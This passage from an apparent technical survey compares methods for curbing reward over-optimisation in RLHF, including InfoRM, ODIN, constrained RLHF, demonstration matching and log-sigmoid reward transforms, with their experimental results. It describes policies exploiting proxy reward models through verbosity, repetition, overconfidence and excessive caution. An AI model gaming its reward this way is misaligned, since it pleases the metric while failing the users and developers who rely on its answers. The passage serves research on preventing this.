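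An extra layer, the encoder, turns the hidden state into a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation τ for each coordinate of the code. The best-performing version had 128 coordinates. The model then draws a code at random, s = μ + τε, where ε is standard normal noise, and a small network g gives the code a score. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big)\;+\;\beta_{\text{IB}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y_w)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y_l)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

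The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. The second penalises information kept about the responses. It measures how far each response's distribution is from a standard normal, which would carry no information because it would be the same for every response. For one coordinate, this divergence is ½(μ² + τ² − 1 − log τ²). A coordinate with μ = 0 and τ = 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the loss. One that carries a sharp signal, with μ = 1 and τ = 0.1, has a divergence of 2.3 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss when β_IB is 0.1. Keeping that signal lowers the total loss only if it reduces the Bradley–Terry loss by more than 0.23.

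Miao and colleagues derive this loss from a more ambitious objective. Let X be the text of the two responses, S their codes and Y the label. The objective is to maximise

$$I(S;Y)-\beta_{\text{IB}}\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The second term covers only what the code reveals about the text beyond its connection with the label. Because that term is hard to calculate, they replace it with I(X;S), which is at least as large. The replacement matters less than it seems to. Since the code depends on nothing but the text, I(X;S|Y) equals I(X;S) − I(S;Y), and the original objective is the same as (1 + β_IB) I(S;Y) − β_IB I(X;S). Both versions therefore reward information about the label and charge for all information about the text. Neither contains any term for quality.

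### InfoRM against other reward models

In the simulated experiments, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 20,000 pairs of responses. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion. Miao and colleagues also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, as Coste and colleagues had done. With the largest proxies, PPO over-optimised when trained against an ordinary reward model, and label noise made this much worse. When PPO was trained against InfoRM, gold reward kept rising to the end of training with both sets of labels.

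With the ordinary reward model, a KL penalty helped up to a weight of 0.001, but heavier penalties lowered the final gold reward, and no weight did as well as InfoRM. When PPO used prompts from Flan, whose tasks differ from the reward models' training data, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model got much worse, while InfoRM's results stayed fairly stable.

The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies on human preferences, and used GPT-4 as the judge. They tuned the learning rate and KL weight of the competing methods. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties. AlpacaFarm is the only set of prompts from outside the training distribution.

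| InfoRM against | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5–12.0 | 54.2–13.3 | 45.1–23.5 | 70.4–11.6 |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 49.0–19.5 | 44.3–11.4 | 38.5–26.3 | 68.6–9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1–23.8 | 49.3–15.9 | 37.3–24.9 | 61.4–10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1–25.5 | 49.3–12.2 | 30.3–29.2 | 63.1–18.3 |

InfoRM won every comparison, but its lead over each rival method was smallest on AlpacaFarm, where it practically tied with WARM. That is awkward for a method whose main claimed advantage is better generalisation. The accuracy of the reward models themselves supports that claim better. InfoRM was no more accurate than the ordinary model on held-out helpfulness comparisons (73.7% against 73.6%), but it was more accurate on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (46.9% against 40.6%).

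The bottleneck also combines well with averaging. On helpfulness prompts, WARM with a bottleneck won 47.6% of comparisons with ordinary WARM and lost 17.2%, so the two methods probably correct partly different errors.

### An alarm for over-optimisation

Developers who train on human preferences have no gold curve to show them when to stop. Miao and colleagues found a possible substitute in InfoRM's codes. After RLHF with an ordinary reward model, many responses were outliers, with codes far from those of the supervised model's responses. The researchers asked GPT-4 to flag over-optimised responses by looking for excessive caution, departures from what the user wanted, and repetitive or meaningless text. Across 16 datasets, most of the flagged responses were outliers.

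Their Cluster Separation Index turns this pattern into a number. A standard algorithm, DBSCAN, groups the codes of the trained policy's responses into clusters C₁ to C_n. For each cluster, the program finds the centre and measures its distance d_i to the nearest response from the supervised model. The index is

$$\mathrm{CSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}|C_i|\,d_i$$

where |C_i| is the number of responses in the cluster. A cluster of 50 responses at a distance of 4 adds 200 to the index, while 450 responses at a distance of 0.2 add only 90. In one run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The proposed stopping rule ends training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes.

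Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm lags behind the policy's behaviour and requires the policy to answer a set of test prompts at every check. They had not tried models above 7 billion parameters, and they found that GPT-4's verdicts depended on the wording of its instructions. The alarm also works only with InfoRM's codes. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden states did not reliably indicate over-optimisation, so a developer who uses an ordinary reward model would also have to train an InfoRM to use the alarm.

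The definition of the index creates two further problems. A policy that drifts at a steady pace never triggers the stopping rule, because each change is about equal to the average of the earlier ones. DBSCAN also gives every point outside a cluster the same label, and the published pseudocode treats these points as one more cluster. If they are scattered in opposite directions, their centre can be close to ordinary responses, so that they add little to the index.

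### From an alarm to a penalty

In October 2025, Miao, Ding and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a distance for each response. If m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes of the supervised model's responses, the Mahalanobis distance of a code s is

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-m)}$$

This distance measures each shift relative to how much the codes normally vary in that direction. A shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations along a coordinate whose standard deviation is 0.1, but only half a standard deviation along one whose standard deviation is 1. On one dataset, this distance separated the responses GPT-4 had flagged from the others, while the two groups overlapped under Euclidean distance.

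If the codes are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the researchers can calculate how unusual each response is. They flag a response as an outlier if the supervised model would produce one at least that distant less than 1% of the time. The share of responses flagged is the new warning sign. It should be about 1% for a policy that has not changed from the supervised model, which gives it a baseline that the old index lacked.

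They also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward during training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\tilde r(x,y)-\eta\,D(s)\big]$$

This penalty can allow changes that a KL penalty would discourage. For example, it doesn't penalise an unusual but harmless opening phrase if the encoder ignores it. The penalty also limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model. InfoRM's score depends only on the code, so a policy whose codes stay within the usual range can only get scores that the reward model already gives to codes in that range. The policy can still exploit any errors in those scores.

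In an appendix, Miao and colleagues prove that the penalty is equivalent to training against the worst reward function consistent with the preference data. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in the code, but InfoRM's scoring network is nonlinear. The penalty's formula closely resembles the uncertainty estimate that Zhang and colleagues use in AdvPO.

The follow-up trained on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and the harmlessness prompts revealed a weakness in the original method. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred and rejected each method's responses to harmlessness prompts when comparing them with responses produced using an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

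| Language model | InfoRM alone | InfoRM with the distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9–28.4 | 42.8–16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6–32.9 | 45.2–20.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.7–37.8 | 33.9–27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1–27.3 | 42.1–18.8 |

Without the penalty, InfoRM lost to this simple baseline on two of the four models. The 2024 paper had reported that InfoRM clearly beat the same baseline on harmlessness prompts, 44.3% to 11.4%. The follow-up reports nearly identical figures for a setting it calls "low hacking-risk", which has two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. InfoRM's large early advantage therefore depended on conditions with less over-optimisation to prevent.

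The new penalty did better than adding a KL penalty to InfoRM. With Llama 2, it won by 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness prompts, but by only 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness prompts.

### When an irrelevant feature predicts the labels

Miao and colleagues describe the bottleneck as filtering out information irrelevant to human preferences. But the training loss measures relevance only by how well information predicts the preference labels. If labellers tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict the labels and can pass through the filter.

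A simplified case shows how strong the prediction has to be. Suppose the reward model sees only which of two responses is longer, and the longer one wins with probability p. Its code can be any noisy copy of that one fact. A very noisy copy that contains a small amount of information about length contains (2p − 1)² times as much about the label, and no other copy has a better ratio. With the objective I(S;Y) − β_IB I(X;S), length therefore stays in the code if and only if

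$$(2p-1)^2>\beta_{\text{IB}}$$

With β_IB = 0.1, the bottleneck keeps length if the longer response wins more than about 66% of comparisons. With β_IB = 0.01, the threshold is 55%. The longer response's share of wins lay between these thresholds in all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, so the stronger bottleneck would remove length in all three and the weaker one in none. These thresholds are only indicative, because InfoRM's actual loss penalises the codes of both responses and deals with many features at once. But the example shows that the bottleneck removes weak predictors and keeps strong ones, whether or not they have anything to do with quality. It would also discard information about a subtle factual error that labellers catch only slightly more often than chance.

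The experiments with flipped labels do not test this, because random flips do not favour any feature. The nearest evidence comes from Miao and colleagues, who found on a dozen datasets that policies trained with InfoRM wrote considerably shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model. They argue that people value detail rather than length itself, and that the bottleneck separated the two. The result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, which is that InfoRM's policies stayed closer to the supervised model in general. A policy that changes less will also lengthen its answers less.

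A direct test would be to add an irrelevant feature to the preference data, such as a stock phrase that appears more often in preferred responses, and check whether the score still depends on it. The 2024 experiments include no such test. The evidence so far supports the bottleneck as a defence against noise and accidental patterns, but there is little evidence that it works against habits that labellers share.

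### A separate output for length

If the developer knows which feature is distorting the reward, the reward model can learn that feature separately. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two output heads on the same hidden state, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). During training, the sum of their outputs has to predict the labels. During reinforcement learning, the developer discards the length head and uses only r_Q.

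The training loss adds terms that push length into the second head:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_Q(y_w)+r_L(y_w)-r_Q(y_l)-r_L(y_l)\big)+\big|\rho(r_Q,\text{length})\big|-\rho(r_L,\text{length})+\big|W_Q\cdot W_L\big|$$

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses, and W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. The loss includes the correlations for both preferred and rejected responses. These terms push the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. The last term makes the heads use perpendicular directions in the hidden state. Setting W_Q to zero would satisfy all the extra terms, so the researchers also fix the size of the weights.

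On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, the quality head's rank correlation with length was 0.008, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. However, the quality head was still much less accurate when labellers had preferred the shorter response. It matched their choice 45.4% of the time, which is better than the ordinary model's 39.3% but worse than guessing. When they had preferred the longer response, it matched their choice 82.4% of the time.

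Labellers chose the longer response in 66% of these pairs. We can calculate that the quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73% of them, and the ordinary model in about 78%. So the quality head still scored the longer response higher more often than labellers chose it, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length.

One likely reason is that the correlation is computed across responses to different prompts, while each comparison involves a single prompt. Suppose two answers to a cooking question are 50 and 100 words long and score 1 and 2, while two answers to a tax question are 300 and 350 words long and score 0.8 and 1.8. Across all four answers, the correlation between score and length is zero, yet the longer answer to each question scores one point higher. The preference data doesn't rule out this pattern, because reward-model scores have no common zero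 point across prompts.

The policies still improved. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value function. They compared policies that wrote answers of similar length to keep GPT-4's bias towards long answers from distorting the results. Policies trained with *ODIN* scored higher at every average length above 210 tokens, even though the competing reward model had a length penalty, a cap on rewards and a larger tuning budget. Eight students who compared answers of matched length also preferred those from the *ODIN* policies, by a wider margin when the answers were longer.

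A simple penalty on the number of tokens helped less than *ODIN*. Such a penalty can correct only a linear relation between score and length, and the developer has to choose how large to make it. *ODIN* avoids both problems, but it requires measuring the unwanted feature in every response. Tokens are easy to count, but flattery and false confidence would each need a separate classifier.

### Preserving what the language model already knows

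*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) traces poor generalisation to a different cause, the random starting weights of the reward model's new output layer. The first training steps adjust the hidden states to suit these weights, which can damage general features that the language model learned in pretraining. The reward model then does worse on responses unlike the preference data it was trained on.

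Their remedy keeps the original output layer alongside the new one. Both read the same hidden states, and the total loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where the second term measures how well the model can still generate text. The researchers tried the DPO loss, a version of it without a reference model, and a loss that only raises the probability of the preferred responses. The last was the simplest and the most stable. They arrived at these losses by imagining an adversary: a reward model that must fit the labels while a policy does its best to earn a high score from it. The closed-form solution for that policy turns the contest into an ordinary loss with text-generation terms. In the final method, however, the text layer has its own weights, so the link to the adversary is a motivation and not a guarantee.

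The table gives the percentage of preference pairs that 2-billion-parameter reward models ranked correctly. The last two columns give results on tests whose prompts and responses differ from the training data.

| Training pairs | Method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary reward model | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
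| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The regularised model trained on a tenth of the data did better on both unfamiliar tests than the ordinary model trained on all of it. Freezing the language model and training only a new output network gave the worst results on nearly every test, so the pretrained features need some adjustment, but it should be limited.

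Yang and colleagues also report less over-optimisation with both best-of-n and PPO. However, their gold model was trained on the whole dataset, and the proxies on 20,000 examples from it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this kind of set-up can hide errors that the gold model and the proxies share.

This method and InfoRM both improve accuracy on unfamiliar responses, although they treat the hidden state in opposite ways. InfoRM discards as much of it as possible while still predicting the labels, whereas Yang and colleagues preserve information that isn't needed to predict them. Both limit how closely the reward model can fit accidental patterns in the preference data, and that may be the more important effect. Neither trains the model to ignore a pattern that runs through all the data.

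### Changing the preference data

Another method, Zhu and colleagues' iterative data smoothing, changes the training data directly. Each pass over the data updates the reward model and then moves every label towards the model's prediction, so a label that started as a certain win for one response gradually becomes a probability.

The method relies on a model learning common comparisons faster than rare ones. In the researchers' three-response example, the data compare A with C only once, and C may win by bad luck. The model starts out predicting 50% and changes slowly because it rarely sees this pair. If each pass moves the label a tenth of the way towards 50%, the label falls from 100% to 56% after 20 passes, and the false result no longer drives C's score towards infinity. The model quickly learns the result for A and B from 1,000 comparisons, so smoothing has little effect there. Zhu and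 colleagues report improvements in such toy problems and with neural networks. However, smoothing cannot remove a preference for length, because the model learns it early from thousands of comparisons.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds training comparisons in which length and format don't predict which response is better. They use responses written for other prompts. A response to the actual prompt beats one written for a different prompt, and two responses written for different prompts count as a tie. For a question about how to boil an egg, a short answer about eggs beats a long essay on tax, which ties with a short note on gardening. A reward model that adds points for length gets both comparisons wrong.

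This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with DPO on the reward model's preferences won 52.5% of comparisons on a benchmark that corrects for answer length, up from 33.5%. But the new pairs mainly teach the reward model to check whether an answer is on topic. It could learn that and still favour the longer of two relevant answers, as the original pairs encourage.

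*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on more closely matched pairs of answers. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that should decide which answer is better, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. Other pairs differ mainly in ways that should not matter and are labelled as ties. The reward model can therefore learn to ignore features that nobody has named. The method depends on the language model's list, because the training treats any quality missing from it as irrelevant.

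*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find a reward model's errors. It trains a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores poorly, then adds these responses to the preference data as rejected examples and retrains the target model. This resembles collecting fresh labels for an optimised policy's responses, but without human labellers. As with an ensemble, the method misses errors that the reward models share.

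### When pressure moves to another feature

Removing one error in the reward can increase the policy's use of another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value function. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

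| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. However, the penalty did not lower accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Chen and colleagues had relied partly on MMLU to show that *ODIN* did not harm the policy's other abilities, and it could have missed this kind of damage.

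The closed-form solution for the optimal policy shows how one correction can affect another feature. Suppose the features of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution, and the proxy reward is a weighted sum of them with a weight of w on length. Removing length from the reward then changes the optimal policy's average confidence by

$$-\,\frac{w}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\text{confidence},\ \text{length})$$

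If the reference policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, perhaps because they leave out qualifications, the covariance is negative and the correction raises confidence. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence stays the same.

The result depends on the reference policy's own responses, which the usual test sets do not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four reference policies for which the same correction to the same reward model has different outcomes, including success, a shift onto another feature, and the removal of something useful. Every score calculated on the fixed test set is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each test response.

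They also retested a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. Across a standard set of prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models then favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original. On mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy with one of the models fell by 3.6 percentage points. A correlation across prompts can hide the opposite pattern within each prompt, a cause similar to the one suggested by *ODIN*'s results.

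Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another feature. Tests of twelve showed that the trained policy or the selected responses improved, but did not measure what else had changed. The methods did not necessarily fail. In 2026, Fein and colleagues developed a method that finds the direction in the hidden state that represents an unwanted feature and removes that direction. In the retest, it still improved results with four of the five reward models.

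Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against each corrected reward model from at least two different reference policies, and recording changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. A result showing no problems would still apply only to the features measured.

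## Aiming for a target reward: constraints, bounded rewards and demonstrations

Even a corrected reward model has some errors, and training that rewards every increase in score will keep moving the policy towards them. Another group of remedies changes the training objective to aim for a score that usually goes with good answers, with little or no reward for exceeding it.

The idea resembles satisficing, accepting any option above a set level instead of searching for the best one. As *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes for simple choice problems, the outcome depends strongly on that level. If only the best option is above it, satisficing is the same as maximising. The methods for language models differ mainly in how they set the level and how they treat scores above it.

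### Constraints on several rewards

Developers often add up several component rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each component can stop tracking quality at a different score, beyond which a higher reward goes with lower quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this score the component's proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Stopping the whole run early may therefore be too late for one component and too soon for another.

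The experiments used one task, in which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, read a snippet of everyday conversation and wrote the next line. One component reward, METEOR, measured how closely the words and phrasing matched the real reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the line had the same intent as the real reply, such as asking a question or giving information. The gold measure was an average of other automatic scores for the quality and diversity of the wording. Neither the rewards nor the gold measure came from human preferences, so the setup is quite different from ordinary RLHF.

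Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on one component at a time, without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold measure rose and then fell. But the two components are correlated, so raising one also changes the other, and the researchers fitted a surface that predicts the gold measure from both scores. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the proxy points found separately, and this pair later worked better as a target.

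In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference policy while the average of each component reward r_i equals its threshold θ_i. The standard way to solve such a problem gives each constraint a weight ξ_i, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts the weights during training:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\xi}\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sum_i \xi_i\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]-\theta_i\big)$$

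PPO improves the policy for the current weights, and each weight then changes in proportion to θ_i − E[r_i]. If the intent threshold is 0.48, the weight on intent rises when the policy averages 0.44 and falls when it averages 0.52. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the score back down.

For fixed weights ξ_i, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(Σξ_i r_i). With a single reward component, this is the closed-form solution for an ordinary KL penalty with λ = 1/ξ. Constraining one reward is therefore a way to find the penalty weight that produces a chosen score, and a KL penalty could reach any policy the constraint can. With several components, the constraints also determine how much weight each component should get.

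The constraint applies only to the average score. In the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 was bad but scored 3, gold reward peaked near λ = 0.83, where the average proxy reward was 0.33. A policy held at exactly that average still gives the bad response about 3% of the time, 30 times as often as before training.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared several ways of using the thresholds:

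| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Stay close to the reference policy, with every component at its threshold | Best at the end of training |
| Stay close to the reference policy, with every component at or above its threshold | Nearly as good, though the intent score kept rising past its threshold |
| Maximise the weighted sum, with no component above its threshold | Worse, probably because training was less stable |
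| Penalise the squared distance from each threshold, using fixed weights | Worse than the two best versions |
| Ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and fixed weights | Worse than the two best versions |

The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers used ten preliminary runs to find the thresholds and another ten to tune the weights of each fixed-weight method. When they trained for three times as long, the constrained policy held up better than ordinary PPO. The result depended on accurate thresholds. Setting them 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final score, and setting them 10% too high brought back over-optimisation.

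### Finding the thresholds

Ten preliminary runs would take a lot of compute for a large model, so the researchers also searched for the thresholds within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only the value of the gold measure at each point it tries. With two thresholds, the method keeps three candidate pairs. The program trains the policy towards each pair, checks the gold measure and replaces the worst pair with a new candidate, so the candidates gradually improve.

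The search took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one, and still performed well. Some searches stopped at a local peak. The policy could reach only a small range of score pairs, so the starting triangle had a fair chance of already containing a good one. The search could be much harder with more reward components.

Both procedures need a gold measure. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a developer could pause training periodically for human evaluation. But a developer could also use the same evaluations to decide when to stop an ordinary run. With a single reward, then, the constraint adds little to early stopping except stability if training continues. It is more useful when several reward components peak at different times.

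Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the method in a setting closer to RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, learned reward models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Many policies have the same average proxy score, so training can move between them without violating the constraint. Dai and colleagues concluded that the proxy score alone may not be enough to identify where over-optimisation begins. They also found that the changing multipliers made training unstable.

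### Matching the reward of a demonstration

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take the target from examples of good answers, so they need no gold measure. For each prompt x, the reward model scores a demonstration y_d, and the policy earns the most by matching that score:

$$r_{\text{match}}(x,y)=-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

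Suppose a demonstration scores 2.0 and the policy can give one response that scores 2.1 and another that scores 6.0. With the ordinary objective and λ = 1, the closed-form solution favours the 6.0 response by a factor of e^3.9, or about 49. With the new objective, the 2.1 response gets a reward of −0.01 and the 6.0 response gets −16, so the optimal policy favours the 2.1 response by a factor of about 8.8 million. This is useful if the score of 6.0 was an error, but training suppresses the response just as strongly if it really was much better than the demonstration. A terrible response that scores −2.0 would get the same reward of −16.

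The squared distance restricts the policy more than a constraint on the average does. For a target t,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-t)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[r]-t\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

A mixture of low scores and a few very high ones can satisfy a constraint on the average. Here the variance term penalises it.

Rita and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, with policies of 7 billion parameters. In the first, the policy continued Wikipedia articles, and the reward was the text's average log-probability per token under a frozen Llama 2 model. Human text averaged −1.95 and the untrained policy's text −2.28. PPO raised the average to −0.19 by repeating the same sentences, and a 70-billion-parameter judge model classified only 1% of the results as human-written. Training the policy to match the demonstrations' reward gave an average of −1.94, and the judge classified 33% as human-written, compared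 with 20% for the untrained policy and 73% for human text. However, simple changes to the untrained policy's sampling also reached 33%.

The second task was to continue positive film reviews from their first ten tokens. The reward came from a sentiment classifier, and the rest of each real review served as the demonstration.

| | Average reward | Judged positive | Judged human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
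| Real reviews | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Before training | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reviews | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| PPO with λ = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| PPO with λ = 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Matching the demonstrations' reward | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

Matching the demonstrations' reward prevented the collapse that occurred when PPO ran without a penalty, and worked better than imitating the reviews directly. But a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 gave slightly better reviews, at a reward well above that of the real ones, so the demonstrations' reward was not the best target. Its advantage was that the researchers did not have to search for λ.

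The third task was summarising Reddit posts. Annotators had compared pairs of generated summaries, and the preferred ones served as demonstrations.

| | Average reward | Average tokens | Judged good | Judged verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 94% | 41% |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 99% | 84% |
| Matching reward only | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 87% |
| PPO with a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 99% | 44% |
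| Matching reward and length | 4.23 | 39 | 99% | 40% |

PPO without a penalty earned a much higher reward on this task with no obvious loss of quality apart from length, so the task cannot show that a target prevents over-optimisation. The policy trained towards the target matched the demonstrations' reward almost exactly, but its summaries were more than three times as long, so texts with the same score can still be very different.

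Adding length as a second reward, with its own target from each demonstration, solved this problem. The program standardises the two squared distances before adding them, so nobody has to choose their relative weight. Ordinary PPO came close only after a search over length penalties. Like *ODIN*, this fix requires someone to notice that length has gone wrong. Rita and colleagues also warn that the judge's verdicts depended heavily on the wording of its instructions and are mainly useful for detecting extreme failures.

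### What the demonstrations limit

When the target comes from demonstrations, training does not reward the policy for scoring higher than they do. Its answers can still be better in ways the score misses, but training does not encourage this. A developer could set the target somewhat higher, but the demonstrations do not show how much higher is safe. For the film reviews, there was some room to aim higher, but only a separate judge could reveal it.

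Rita and colleagues suggest collecting better demonstrations by selecting the best examples from a larger dataset, asking annotators to mark especially good answers or taking answers from a stronger model. The method also works only on prompts that have a demonstration. For other prompts, they suggest training a model to predict what a demonstration would score, but they did not test this. Such a model could make its own errors, although the policy could not raise the target score by changing its answers.

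Demonstrations can also supply the reward itself. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe a method that trains a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the policy's responses. If D is the probability it gives that a response is a demonstration, the reward is log D − log(1 − D). This is zero when the discriminator cannot tell, and negative when it recognises the policy's work. The discriminator could learn to recognise a 138-token summary among 40-token demonstrations, even if a fixed reward model gave both the same score. The policy's goal is still to resemble the demonstrator, however. (Some versions of DPO use good responses more directly, by adding a supervised loss on them.)

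### Rewards that level off

A less restrictive approach lets higher scores keep earning more, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score with

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_0(x)\big)$$

where r₀(x) is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They derive this formula from a definition of the goal. Call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r₀). Suppose we want the responses that the reference policy would give if it gave only good ones. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x)·P(good|x, y), and raising the second factor to the power 1/λ controls how strongly goodness counts. The result matches the closed-form solution for a reward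 u if u is the logarithm of P(good).

The transformed score differs most from the raw score among responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At λ = 1, the raw score makes the optimal policy favour the second by a factor of 10, while the transformed score makes it do so by only 1%. With a reference score of 2.0, the transformation reduces the factor favouring the 6.0 response over the 2.1 response from 49 to 1.9. Far below the reference, the transformed score rises almost linearly with the raw score, so improving a poor response still raises the reward substantially.

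The transform limits how much an overrated response can gain, but the limit depends on the KL penalty. The transformed reward is never above 0, and it is −log 2 for a response at the reference level. The optimal policy can therefore favour an overrated response over one at the reference level by a factor of at most 2^(1/λ), which is 2 at λ = 1 and 1,024 at λ = 0.1. The next table applies this to the earlier three-response example, with the good response as both the reference and the demonstration.

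| Expected gold reward | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.17 | −1.90 | −2.00 |
| Log-sigmoid of the score | 0.15 | 0.40 | −1.28 |
| Squared distance from the demonstration's score | 0.21 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

With the transform, gold reward still collapses once the penalty is weak enough. But it peaks at about 0.41, compared with 0.18 for the raw score, so the transform raises the peak as well as delaying the collapse. Matching the demonstration does best because the example suits it. The good response scores exactly the same as the demonstration, while the bad one does not.

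The transform also leaves the order of the responses to each prompt unchanged, so best-of-n with a single reward model still picks the same response, the most overrated one.

### Choosing a reference and combining rewards

The reference score has to vary by prompt, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero, which did worse than the raw score. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of scores among 64 responses from the reference policy, and trained a small model to predict it. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Neither choice requires a gold measure or human demonstrations, though setting the percentile still requires a judgement about how good a response needs to be.

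They trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO at several KL weights, using 220-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed reward gave better results than the raw one at every KL divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on them for judging. With the transformed reward, fewer responses scored very high or very low.

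The transformed reward also reduced two known shortcuts, answering in lists and telling users to consult a professional. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles had not prevented the spread of lists. A reward that levels off limits the gain from any high score, including a mistaken one that other reward models would also give.

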